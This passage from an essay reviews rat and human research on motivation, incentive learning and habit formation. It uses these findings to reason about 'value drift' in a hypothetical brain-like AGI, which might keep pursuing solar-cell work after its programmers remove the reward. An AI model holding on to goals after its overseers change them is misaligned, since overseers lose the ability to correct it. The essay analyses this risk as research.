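Van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, derive the reversal by treating the usefulness of an outcome as roughly motivation times the amount received, where motivation is the desired level of a resource minus its current level. If a rat's ideal sodium level is 10 and its actual level is 12, its motivation is −2, and one unit of salt is worth −2. If its level falls to 4, the same unit is worth +6. This requires the rat to remember that the lever predicts salt. Remembering only that the lever is worth −1 wouldn't be enough, because that number isn't linked to sodium. Robinson and Berridge likewise conclude that the reversal drew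 on a memory of the salty taste itself.

However, van Swieten and Bogacz built their model partly to explain dopamine recordings by Cone and colleagues that fit the instant reversal less well. Rats trained with a salt cue when their sodium was normal, and tested when it was low, showed a dopamine response to the salt but not to the cue. They seemed to have learned nothing about the cue. Rats trained when their sodium was low lost their response to the cue when their sodium was normal, so in that direction the learned response did follow the body's state.

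Dopamine may be a poor guide to whether rats want salt. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), the taste of salt normally lowered the activity of dopamine neurons in six rats, but raised it when the rats were short of sodium. Yet blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a main target of those neurons, didn't reduce their appetite for salt. So the rats in Cone's experiment might have approached a salt lever despite the missing dopamine response.

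The formula also allows for a lasting change. Zhang and colleagues argue that repeated heavy use of drugs such as amphetamine or cocaine can make the brain's reward circuits overreactive long after the drug has worn off, which amounts to κ staying high. An addict could then feel a stronger pull toward the drug than before without expecting or getting any more pleasure from it. This would count as value drift without any new learning about the drug.

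### When the animal has to find out first

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine got a very different result with thirst. As Byrnes describes their experiment, hungry rats learned that pressing a lever gave them sugar water and pulling a chain gave them food pellets. The researchers then tested the rats when they were thirsty and no longer hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. A rat that understood its situation should have preferred the lever, but these rats pressed it no more often than they pulled the chain.

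Other rats had earlier sessions in which they occasionally received sugar water and pellets, with no lever or chain present. Rats that had these sessions while thirsty later pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain, but rats that had them while hungry showed no preference. The rats apparently had to drink sugar water while thirsty to learn that it is especially good in that state. Psychologists call this incentive learning.

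Another laboratory failed to reproduce the result with weaker sugar water, and so did Dickinson and Balleine when they tried it. They suggested that the weaker solution tasted like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty, so the rats had nothing left to learn about it. This makes the loophole in the salt experiment harder to dismiss, because experience from long before an experiment can evidently affect the result.

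In a single system, rewards can follow a change in the drives immediately while learned desires lag behind. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) describes a computer model of a rat in which the reward for a drink is how much closer its taste suggests it will bring the body to its ideal sodium level. This reward changes as soon as the body's needs do. But the learned desire to drink from a particular tube, represented by the value of that action, changes only a little each time the simulated rat tries it.

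### Why one desire changes at once and another doesn't

In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) attribute the difference to the type of learning. The salt lever was a Pavlovian cue, because the salt followed it regardless of what the rat did. They argue that the brain can recalculate how attractive such a cue is from the outcome it predicts. When an animal chooses an action for its result, it may instead rely on its memory of how good that result was. A rat that has only found strong salt disgusting has no memory of enjoying it, so it may have to taste the salt again before acting to get it.

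Byrnes thinks that whether a learned desire follows a change in need depends on how soon the result comes. In his account, a need can alter a desire through two kinds of Thought Assessor. One predicts the overall rating of good or bad, and it can learn that drinking is good when thirsty only from drinking while thirsty. Others predict specific things, such as an imminent taste of salt, and innate circuits respond to these predictions with fixed rules, for instance that this taste is good if the body lacks sodium. This second route needs no experience of the new state, but he suggests that its predictions fade over a few seconds or a few intermediate steps. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt arrived the moment it withdrew, whereas Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to press the lever, walk to a tray and push open a flap.

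The flap provides the best evidence for this view. Rats that had learned to work for food while hungry were tested when full. They kept pressing the lever but mostly didn't open the flap. Rats that had learned while full and were tested when hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. Rats perform both actions to get food, so the type of learning doesn't obviously explain why only one changed with their hunger. The smell of food behind the flap might explain the difference, but a more careful experiment in 1995 again found that incentive learning mattered more for distant results than for nearly immediate ones.

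Using salt in place of sugar water doesn't remove the delay problem. In 1983 Dickinson and a colleague trained rats in a cage with salt water behind one door and plain water behind the other. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt door, and the plain-water door opened by itself. For the others, the doors were swapped. When the researchers later made the rats short of sodium, both groups pressed the lever equally often, although it had given salt to only one group. Rats that had tasted more salt during training pressed more. Byrnes suggests that being in the cage aroused a general expectation of salt, and that pressing the lever was an obvious way to act on the resulting excitement.

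Dickinson noticed something similar in himself. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the fruit, and he gagged when he tasted it. He had still wanted watermelon from a distance after acquiring an aversion to it.

In January 2026 Byrnes added that he had oversimplified, since after gagging Dickinson would presumably have felt his stomach turn at the thought of watermelon. Some bodily predictions can therefore apply further in advance than the story suggests. Delay still explains more of these results than the type of learning does, but the evidence comes mostly from rats, and people may be able to feel the effects of a new need further ahead of time.

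An AGI's important desires would mostly concern results that are many steps away. The rat experiments suggest that these desires would be the slowest to follow a change in the drives.

### Reactions that confirm themselves

Even direct experience corrects a learned reaction only if the brain registers an error. In Byrnes's account of phobias, it often doesn't, because the fearful prediction itself sets off the body's alarm. If a spider bites someone, the pain causes innate circuits to raise the alarm, and the circuit that predicts alarm learns from this. If a harmless spider sits on the wall, the innate circuits receive no separate evidence about it, so they follow the prediction and raise the alarm. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* calls this "defer-to-predictor mode" and links it to what the blogger Scott Alexander called "trapped priors" in 2021.

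The Rescorla–Wagner rule shows why this prevents correction. With p as the predicted alarm and y as the alarm that actually occurs, it reads:

p ← p + α(y − p)

If the prediction has no effect on the innate circuits and they classify the spider as harmless, y is 0, and with α at 0.5 a single encounter halves the fear. If the prediction fully determines their output, y equals p, so the error is zero and the fear never changes. If the alarm is 99 percent as strong as predicted, each encounter reduces the fear by half a percent, and halving it takes about 140 encounters. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a fear could survive many harmless encounters without being permanent.

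Completely self-confirming fear is probably rare, because therapists often cure phobias by exposing people to what they fear in small, planned steps. Avoidance could also explain why phobias last. Someone who always leaves the room never learns that the spider was harmless, just as the banker who stays ashore never tests his longing for the sea. If avoidance is the whole cause, ordinary encounters should gradually remove the fear in someone who can't leave, whereas on Byrnes's account they may have little effect.

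Desires could become trapped in the same way. Byrnes thinks the brain's actual rating of a thought as good or bad can also follow the predicted rating, sometimes entirely. A plan would then seem good because the brain predicted that it would. This hardly matters for a snack, because tasting it soon provides an independent test of the prediction, but a plan that takes twenty years may get no such test until it is finished.

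### With other drives in place

Distant desires should lag behind a change in drives, whatever the drives are, as long as the machine stores finished values and revises them from experience. The solar-cell AGI would keep wanting better cells for a while after its programmers deleted the reward. If someone also gave it a different job, the desire could last indefinitely, like the banker's longing.

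Besides the learning rule, the instant reversal requires separate predictions of particular experiences and a reward function that responds to those predictions. An AGI with a single critic and no such predictions would have only the slow route. An AGI with both features would still respond immediately only to changes that its reward function covered. Rats probably have an innate rule about sodium because a severe shortage can kill them, but an AGI would have a similar rule only if someone wrote it.

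Unless engineers left out the feature that allows them, self-confirming reactions could also arise under any drives, but the drives would affect which reactions became self-confirming. A reward function that measured the efficiency of each finished cell would soon correct a false hope about a new material, but it would provide no independent evidence about a factory that the AGI was still planning.

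## How repeated actions become independent of reward

Under the temporal difference rule, a learned value fades if the learner keeps acting on it and gets no reward. Habits may be an exception, because in a habit the usual cue sets off an action regardless of what its result is now worth. Collingwood (2025), in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, gives the example of someone who means to buy milk after work but starts drafting an urgent email in her head and turns left for home, even though she still wants the milk.

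Neuroscientists disagree about what stored information makes her turn left. It could be an old estimate of how good the turn is, or a record of how often she has made it. If the turn keeps bringing her no reward, the estimate should fall, but the record would grow stronger each time she turned left.

### A habit as a stored value

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) treats habits as a product of ordinary value learning. It compares two ways a hungry rat can decide whether to press a lever that drops a food pellet into a tray. In tree search, the rat works through the branching possibilities of actions and their results. For example, pressing produces a pellet, going to the tray gets the pellet, and pellets are good. Alternatively, the rat can look up a cached value, a single number learned from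 past rewards for pressing the lever.

Looking up a stored value is quick, but the value was computed earlier, so it lags behind any change. If an experimenter makes the rat sick after it eats some pellets away from the lever, only tree search immediately gives a lower value for pressing. Outcome devaluation, the standard test for habit, relies on this difference. Experimenters make a reward worthless and see whether the animal continues the trained action. They deliver no reward during the test, so the animal can't learn anything new from it. In the classic experiments, rats pressed less after moderate training but kept pressing after extensive training.

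To explain the switch, Daw and colleagues propose that the brain relies on whichever estimate is less uncertain. Tree search makes good use of limited experience, because one new fact about the tray changes the estimated value of every action that leads there. That fact spreads through the cached values one step at a time, so they are less reliable early in training. But each step of a search adds some error, because the brain has to take shortcuts such as ignoring some branches, and practice doesn't remove this error. With enough training, the cached value becomes the less uncertain estimate for actions some distance from the reward.

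In Daw and colleagues' simulations, cached values eventually controlled lever pressing, while tree search continued to control going to the tray, which was one step from the food. If this is right, the actions most likely to become habits are those many steps from any reward. Learned desires for distant results also seem slowest to adjust when the drives change, so an AGI with long projects could have both problems at once.

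### A habit as a record of repetition

Over a century ago the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed a "law of exercise", by which people tend to repeat what they have done before whether or not it brought a reward. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, turned a similar idea into a computational model. For each action in a given situation, the model keeps a habit strength H and updates it every time the situation comes up:

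H ← H + α(a − H)

Here a is 1 for the action the learner takes and 0 for every other action, and α is the learning rate. The difference in brackets is the action prediction error, which measures how unexpected the action was. The formula has the same form as the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with the action in place of the reward.

Suppose a woman orders a cheese sandwich at the same shop every day. With α at 0.05 and H starting at 0, her habit strength after n orders is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. After 50 orders, the shop switches to a cheese that gives her no pleasure, but she keeps ordering the sandwich. The table compares her habit strength with a cached value that is updated at the same rate from a reward of 1 per sandwich.

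| Orders so far | Reward from the latest sandwich | Cached value | Habit strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.99 |

Losing the reward doesn't affect habit strength as long as she keeps ordering the sandwich. Staying away from the shop doesn't weaken the habit either, because the formula applies only when she is there. Only ordering something else lowers H. If she switches to soup after the first 50 sandwiches, the soup habit will be the stronger one after 13 orders of soup, since each order strengthens the soup habit and weakens the sandwich habit.

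Whether she does switch depends on how the model shares control between habit and goal. The model adds the two influences to get an overall drive D toward each action (a tendency to act, unrelated to the innate drives):

D(a) = w × β_h × H(a) + (1 − w) × β_g × Q(a)

In this formula, a is an action, Q(a) is its expected reward as estimated by the goal-directed system, w is habit's share of control, and β_h and β_g are scaling constants. The higher an action's D, the more likely the learner is to take it. Suppose cheese has a habit strength of 0.92 and an expected reward of 0, soup has a habit strength of 0 and an expected reward of 1, and both constants are 1. Then D is 0.92w for cheese and 1 − w for soup, so she is more likely to order cheese than soup when w is above about 0.52.

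The share w isn't fixed. In Collingwood's version of the model, simplified to one type of reward, it is:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(w_g × g − w_h × h − w_0))

Here h measures how unequal the habit strengths are, g measures how much the expected rewards of the actions differ, and w_g, w_h and w_0 are constants. Habit has more control when one action is much more practiced than the rest, and less when the choice makes a large difference to the expected reward. If everything in the shop became equally bad, g would fall to 0 and habit would have more control than before. The formula for g also weights each action by how likely the learner is to take it. A good soup she almost never orders therefore adds little to g, and a strong habit can persist even though she knows of something better.

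The habit system counts every action, including planned ones. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* that planned behavior can therefore become habit. In one of their simulations, action A earned a reward half the time and action B never did. After 1,000 trials, the researchers swapped the reward probabilities. The goal-directed system soon preferred B, but the habit system began to favor B only much later, once the learner was choosing it consistently.

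### Where the predictions differ

Outcome devaluation can't distinguish the two accounts. Both predict that a well-trained rat will keep pressing, because the test delivers no pellets and is usually too short for the cached value to fall much. Their predictions differ when the animal keeps acting and learns that the action no longer brings reward.

In contingency degradation tests, experimenters break the link between action and reward, for instance by making each lever press delay the food. Collingwood repeats an argument by Dezfouli and Balleine that an animal relying on cached values should learn that waiting is now worth more than pressing. Habitual animals are slow to learn this, which counts against the cached-value account. But cached values would also change slowly if the learning rate were low, so it matters how long the animals take to adjust.

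The accounts also differ about actions that are frequent but poorly rewarded. An action taken 500 times for a small reward should have a low cached value and a high habit strength. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) varied how often people made a response separately from how much it earned. Choosing a response more often during training led to a stronger habit in the later test, and this kind of habit had little relation to value-based measures.

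Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, had 70 people steer a figure around a grid. Participants had six seconds to make four moves that would collect a target number of points. The screen always showed a default route, which was a good choice at the start of each block but often became a worse one as the target changed. The model that best explained people's choices combined reward seeking with a count of how often they had already used each route. The strength of the bias toward repeated routes varied considerably between people. The result suggests that repetition affects choice independently of reward, though the study did not test habit formation, and an hour of play would be a short time to form a habit.

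The brain could easily use both mechanisms, and perhaps others. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) describes a theory by Balleine and Dezfouli in which practice joins separate actions into a chunk. A regular tea drinker, for example, decides to make tea, and each step then triggers the next. The paper also discusses an experiment by Morris and Cushman in which both cached values and chunks seemed to contribute to people's choices. Repetition therefore probably has some effect of its own, but nobody has shown that it accounts for everything people call a habit.

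### A dopamine signal for repeated actions

If brains learn from repetition, some signal should carry the action prediction error. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine released in the tail (rear) of the striatum is a good candidate in mice.

In their task, a thirsty mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard a short burst of overlapping tones. If most of the tones were low, the reward was at a port on one side, and if most were high, it was on the other. Expert mice did much worse when the researchers used a drug to silence the tail of the striatum. Silencing the dorsomedial striatum, an area that other research links to goal-directed action, didn't impair them. Mice that lost the tail of the striatum before training learned more slowly and never did as well as intact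 mice. The same happened to mice that lost only the dopamine neurons supplying the tail, although they moved from port to port as quickly as before.

The researchers then recorded dopamine with a fluorescent sensor. In the ventral striatum, near the front, dopamine followed reward, as the usual theory predicts. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mouse turned toward the side opposite the recording site, and reward barely affected it.

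The signal depended on how predictable a movement was, which a plain movement signal would not. It shrank as the mice learned the task, even after the researchers allowed for changes in speed and turning angle. It was also smaller if the mouse had responded the same way the last time it heard the same sound. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the signal for the familiar movement grew again. A reward that was larger or smaller than expected had no significant effect on the signal. These results fit an action prediction error, though task events accounted for only about 5.5 percent of the variation in the signal over a session, compared with 31 percent in the ventral striatum.

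To test whether the signal could cause learning, Greenstreet and colleagues used light to trigger dopamine release on one side of the brain as the mouse was choosing, on trials when the sound favored the port on the opposite side. Over a session, the mice developed a bias toward that port. The light didn't push them toward it on the trial when it was delivered, so the bias came from learning. Dopamine released at the outcome had no such effect. In a separate test, the mice neither sought out nor avoided the place where they received the stimulation. As far as these tests could detect, the signal made mice repeat a response without making anything seem good or bad to them.

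However, this signal can't teach a mouse which port is correct. In the researchers' computer model, a learner with only action prediction errors never learned the task, because it began by going left and right at random and then repeated both equally. A learner with only reward prediction errors did learn it, and one with both learned faster. Reward had to produce a preference for the correct side before repetition could strengthen it. The mice showed the same order. Silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, and the effect began to grow consistently once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65 percent of the time.

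The model also suggests how control could pass from reward to repetition without a sharing rule like the one above. The researchers assumed that the value-based system's tendency to choose an action decays when rewards are no longer surprising, which leaves the repeated response controlling behavior. Other work on the striatum supports this assumption, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Responses stored this way may last a long time. Greenstreet and colleagues cite research on the equivalent region in primates, where learned responses lasted more than 100 days without reward.

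Collingwood fitted competing models to the same recordings and found that action prediction errors explained them better than reward prediction errors did. This supports the interpretation but isn't an independent replication. Collingwood's supervisor, Rafal Bogacz, had proposed one of the original theories of action prediction errors. Greenstreet and colleagues also saw dopamine responses to threats in the same mice, and suggest that separate groups of neurons may carry the two signals.

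It is also unclear whether habits in the strict sense depend on this signal. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's announcement *Scientists discover new way the brain learns* (2025), group leader Marcus Stephenson-Jones describes "a mechanism that we think is responsible for habits", but his team was still testing whether habits need it.

### Can a habit change a goal?

The woman who wanted milk can turn the car around without changing her goals. If she overrides the habit often enough, the new turn will become habitual instead. For the same reason, Stephenson-Jones's institute suggests that replacing a bad habit, for example by chewing nicotine gum instead of smoking, may work better than just trying to stop.

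Habits are harder to separate from goals if a habit is a cached value, because a cached value is already a judgment that something is good. Hackel and colleagues, whose work Melnikoff and colleagues summarize, found that people liked a partner more the more reward they had received for interacting with that partner. They also kept choosing the partner regardless of what they currently knew about the partner's value. This looks much more like an outdated desire than an automatic action such as taking a wrong turn on the way home.

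Even a pure routine might change goals indirectly, through habits of thought. In Byrnes's account, the actor produces thoughts as well as movements, so repetition might strengthen thoughts too. Collingwood notes that researchers often describe rumination in depressed patients as a "mental habit". A thought that keeps coming to mind is more likely to be active when a reward arrives, and credit assignment gives value to active thoughts. Someone who thinks about her novel on every walk might come to love the novel partly because she enjoys the walks. This effect should be limited, because a fully expected reward adds no value. The evidence is also thin, since Greenstreet's mice were learning movements, and a similar signal for thoughts may not exist.

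People may also infer their values from what they do. A man who has bought ecological products for years might conclude that he cares about the environment. Verplanken and Sui found higher self-esteem in people who felt that such habits reflected their true selves. Melnikoff and colleagues find it plausible that people repeat these actions because self-expression is rewarding, or that they infer their values partly from seeing themselves repeat the actions. A correlation can't show whether the values or the habits come first. In a brain-like AGI, the inference alone would change only the world model. The machine would believe that it was the kind of system that buys ecological products. To turn this belief into a desire, it would need something like the human drives that make it pleasant to think well of oneself.

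The most likely route is through experience, because a routine affects which rewards the learner encounters. Suppose the solar-cell AGI starts every project by testing silicon, only out of habit. Its successes would then mostly involve silicon, so concepts related to silicon would gain value, while its estimates for other materials would stay as they were when it last tried them. Even a planner that chose freely between materials would be using values that the routine had shaped. This would happen with any drives that reward a good solar cell, and with most other drives. The effect requires the routine to keep running unchecked, and it would be weaker if the planner sometimes tried another material for good reasons.

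The repetition rule contains no reward, so it would work the same way if engineers replaced every innate drive. The drives would affect only which actions the machine took often enough to strengthen. But this prediction applies only to a machine that has such a rule, and engineers could leave it out. If habits partly store the results of planning, as Byrnes thinks, an AGI would probably need some way to store them too, because searching through long chains of consequences takes a lot of computation. A habit strength of 0.92 doesn't record why the action was worth taking, but the AGI could instead store each plan with the goal it served and check the plan again when the goal changed.

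## What experiments show about habits in animals and people

Anthony Dickinson and C. D. Adams developed the outcome-devaluation test with rats around 1980. After a hungry rat has learned to press a lever for food, the experimenters make the food less appealing while the rat is away from the lever. They may let the rat eat until it is full, or pair the food with lithium chloride, a drug that causes nausea. They then test the rat without giving it any food, so it has to rely on what it already knows.

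As de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, a rat will immediately press less only if it knows that pressing produces this food and can judge the food by its current needs. If it keeps pressing, the test can't tell us whether it has a strong habit or is just bad at planning.

The review *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment in which Adams used lithium chloride. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, a long series of studies replicated Adams's finding that extensively trained rats keep pressing the lever. Researchers call this the overtraining effect, and it is the main experimental reason for thinking that practice turns goal-directed actions into habits.

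### Rats that break the pattern

Some rats don't form the habit even after long training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, 44 rats pressed a lever for alcohol. After 50 sessions, and again after at least 100, they still pressed less if they had just drunk alcohol than if they had just drunk sugar water. Over time, some rats became more sensitive to this devaluation and others less.

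*Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports that other rats ignored the reward's devaluation after two or eight training sessions but responded to it after 16, the reverse of the usual order.

Habits can also form very quickly. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, each trial began with the lever sliding into the cage, an obvious cue for the 13 rats. They were sensitive to devaluation after one session but lost that sensitivity within a few more. The rate of reward seems to matter too. In the first experiment of *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, extensively trained rats stayed sensitive if a reward became available about every 90 seconds, but not if it became available about every 15 seconds. De Wit and colleagues cite other work in which rats trained extensively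 with a choice between two responses stayed goal-directed.

The number of repetitions alone is therefore a poor predictor of habit formation. A brain-like AGI that ran one procedure on a clear signal, with frequent rewards, would resemble the rats that formed habits quickly, while one that regularly chose between methods with different results would be more like the rats that didn't.

Parts of one routine can also respond differently when the reward loses its value. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training* reports that after long training, mice kept pressing a lever for a devalued reward but licked less and checked the food tray less often. Daw and colleagues' simulations had the same pattern.

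### One success and five failures in people

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, reported the overtraining effect in people. Participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed buttons when abstract pictures appeared. One picture and button earned M&Ms, and another pair earned corn chips. One group of 16 people trained for 16 minutes in one day. Another group trained six times as long over three days, and the researchers analyzed 15 of them after excluding an outlier. Everyone then ate one of the foods until it was no longer pleasant. In a three-minute test without rewards, the one-day group pressed less for that food, while the three-day group kept pressing for it. The result held with the outlier included.

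De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce the effect in larger groups. The last column of the table gives the Bayes factor, which here is how many times better the data fit "no overtraining effect" than "an overtraining effect", so a value near 1 favors neither.

| People | Task | Less training | More training | Bayes factor against an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials | 1.77 |
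| 72 | Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials | 0.71 |
| 43 | Press a key to win coins | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials | 4.04 |
| 64 | Copy of Tricomi's task, New York | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses | 3.96 |
| 51 | Copy of Tricomi's task, Amsterdam | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses | 3.71 |

The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of extra training, but the pattern was odd, since people with 48 trials differed somewhat from those with 4 while people with 96 trials didn't. In all five experiments, participants cut back on the response that had become pointless. For instance, after the researchers disconnected one of the two shock electrodes, responses to its signal fell by 74 percent, while responses to the live electrode's signal fell by 2 percent. Some pointless responding remained, especially in the two copies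 of Tricomi's task, but extra training didn't increase it.

De Wit and colleagues suggested several explanations. Their participants heard every day that they didn't have to keep pressing, whereas Tricomi's heard it only on the first day. Stress from the noisy scanner might also have promoted habits in the original study. That now looks unlikely, because a team led by Rani Gera repeated the experiment in a scanner and found no overtraining effect, as Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) report in *The evaluation of devaluation*. A larger multi-site project led by Eva Pool didn't find one either.

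Three days may be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new everyday habit, with a range from 18 to 254.

### Longer training and different tests

Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, moved the experiment out of the laboratory. They gave 133 people a smartphone game in which they landed a spaceship and dug for gold worth real money. People could play whenever they liked, and the median was about 54 entries a day. One group on day 3, and two others on day 10, received a message that the warehouse was full, which meant that any more gold that day would be worthless, though each entry still cost a little.

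Longer training made people less sensitive to this message. According to the fitted model, entries fell to about 12 percent of the previous day's level in the three-day group, and to about 23 and 28 percent in the ten-day groups, so most of the playing stopped even after ten days of training. The evidence is less consistent than those figures suggest, because an index of how far each person adapted averaged 0.47 after short training and 0.45 after long training. The share of people who stopped completely didn't differ significantly either.

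Nebe and colleagues published a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data. Besides the rewarded task in which repetition strengthened habit, it included a task with no external reward. People who had chosen an item more often in this task also showed a stronger habit for it later. This is some of the best human evidence for a learning process that counts repetitions. But the researchers compared six laboratory tasks that supposedly measure habit, and found no evidence that the measures were related to each other or to the habits people reported in daily life. A strong habit on one of these tasks may therefore reveal little about how someone would behave on another or outside the lab.

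Perhaps devaluation is just the wrong test for people. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, tried contingency degradation instead. They measured the link between action and reward as:

ΔP = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action)

During training, pressing a key in a one-second window earned coins 60 percent of the time and waiting earned nothing, so ΔP was 0.6. In the test, pressing still earned coins 60 percent of the time but waiting earned them 90 percent of the time, so ΔP was −0.3 and the best strategy was to wait.

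In the first of three preregistered experiments, 50 students trained for 24 two-minute blocks with one picture and 6 with another, over three days. When waiting became the better choice, pressing fell from 90 to 38 percent of windows for the heavily trained picture and from 88 to 36 percent for the other. The data favored no overtraining effect by about seven to one, and the other two experiments also found no such effect.

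People's ratings of whether pressing helped or hurt varied widely, which suggests a problem with this test. Someone who presses in every window never learns that waiting works better, so they may keep pressing because they don't know this.

### When there is no time to think

If people form habits but override them, the habits should show when overriding is difficult. In an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, people practiced a key press for each of several Phoenician letters, and then had to learn new keys for some of the letters. They did so easily, but went back to the old keys when they had to answer very quickly.

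Time pressure doesn't always reveal an effect of longer practice. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, Watson, Gladwin and colleagues (2022) gave people 600 milliseconds during training to decide whether to collect an ice cream from a passing van or scooter. The correct choice depended on which ice creams were worth points. When these values changed, earlier learning interfered, and people made more mistakes on vehicles that now required a different response. The interference was no greater for vehicles they had seen more often, although people said their responses to those vehicles felt more automatic.

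David Luque and colleagues did find an effect of longer practice when they set a half-second limit and measured how much people slowed down when switching responses. *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* (Michiels, Man and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of effect in 33 people using a related task. Participants fed cookies to one of two aliens. Feeding a cookie to the alien that liked it earned 100 points in gold or diamonds, and feeding it to the other earned 5. During the first two days, some cookies appeared 3.5 times as often as others. On the third day, the researchers announced that one reward, such as gold, was now worth nothing, so people had to give the cookies that had earned it to the other alien for 5 points. Compared with training, people lost more speed and accuracy on the cookies they had practiced most.

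Practice probably does make people slower to switch, and an independent preregistered study has replicated Luque's result. But the size of the slowdown is hard to interpret because people were already faster and more accurate on the heavily practiced cookies. Even if everyone had dropped to the same speed on all cookies, the practiced ones would have shown a larger slowdown. The effect is also much weaker than the one in Adams's rats, which went on working for food that made them sick. Luque's participants mostly managed to switch, but more slowly.

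### When a worthless reward still has value

Pool's and Gera's teams explained their failed replications differently. Most participants in both the short and long training groups hadn't adjusted to the devaluation. Both teams concluded that the task produces habits within a single day, so extra training can make little difference.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues argue that many of these people were still pursuing a goal. Someone who is full of M&Ms may want some for later, think a high score will please the experimenter, or have claimed to be full just to finish sooner. To test this, the team replaced food with money and made the devalued outcome a loss. They trained 55 people for one day and 52 for three. Training length again had no effect, but this time most participants adapted. The devaluation tended to have been less effective for those who kept responding, some of whom had misunderstood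 the instructions. In the data from Pool's and Gera's teams, habit-like responding also depended on how well the devaluation had worked.

They add that if one day of practice produced a habit, three days should produce a stronger one, and a good test should detect the difference. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because a habit could reach its full strength early in such a simple task. The results with money are better evidence. They show that a researcher can easily mistake an undetected goal for a habit, but they don't show that people lack habits.

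An observer of an AGI could make the same mistake. If its programmers removed the reward for making solar cells and the AGI kept making them, the cause might be habit, or it might be some other benefit of making them, such as access to a larger laboratory.

### Do habits serve goals?

Psychologists disagree about whether any habit is free of goals. In one example from this dispute, a professor walks to the door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, hold that the familiar surroundings trigger the old route directly. Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020), in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, argue that habits do respond to changes in the value of a goal and the chance of reaching it, though perhaps slowly, because people pay less attention to the results of a routine. If a habit lasts long after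 its original goal has gone, they think it has probably become attached to another goal.

Wood and colleagues' most vivid evidence comes from a cinema, where people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the movies ate stale popcorn even though they reported disliking it. People with weaker habits ate less stale popcorn than fresh. In a meeting room with music videos, both groups preferred fresh popcorn. Jan De Houwer, a critic of this research, suggested that regular moviegoers value eating popcorn as part of the outing. Wood and colleagues reply that those people would then have said they liked the popcorn more, and that critics can always invent another goal. They are right about the second point, but someone can value a ritual without enjoying the taste. De Houwer's explanation also fits the meeting room result, because eating popcorn there wasn't part of an outing.

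An experiment with carrots is harder to explain in this way. Hungry people learned to choose carrots when they saw an abstract image, and later chose between carrots and M&Ms. Those with extensive training chose carrots more often when the image was on the screen than when it wasn't, though an arbitrary image has no obvious connection to anyone's reasons for eating carrots. Findings on fatigue provide further support. On days when people tired themselves by using their non-dominant hand, they did fewer of their occasional behaviors but kept up their frequent ones, whether these helped or hindered their goals.

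The best evidence that goals, rather than habits, drive well-practiced responses is how easily people change those responses once they know that what they want has changed. De Houwer's team trained people to press keys for points, then told them that different keys would earn the points, and people switched flexibly. Wood and colleagues reanalyzed the response times and found that people were slower on the items designed to create habits, as if they first had to suppress the old response. This difference had almost disappeared after 36 trials. In *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, De Houwer, Buabang and colleagues (2023) call the reanalysis misleading and argue that a finer analysis of the same data supports the goal-based explanation.

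A cue can probably bring a practiced response to mind without a goal, though Wood and colleagues accept that people can override the response if they have enough time and motivation. Kruglanski and Szumowska may still be right that goals drive many habits that last for years, since most long routines bring people some benefit.

The two accounts have different implications for value drift. If Wood and colleagues are right, a routine can continue without the system wanting anything from it. But a habit that has become attached to a new goal involves a new learned desire, which is value drift in the strict sense. The new goal would also need some source of value, so whether this happened in a machine would depend partly on the machine's drives.

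### How long it takes and how long it lasts

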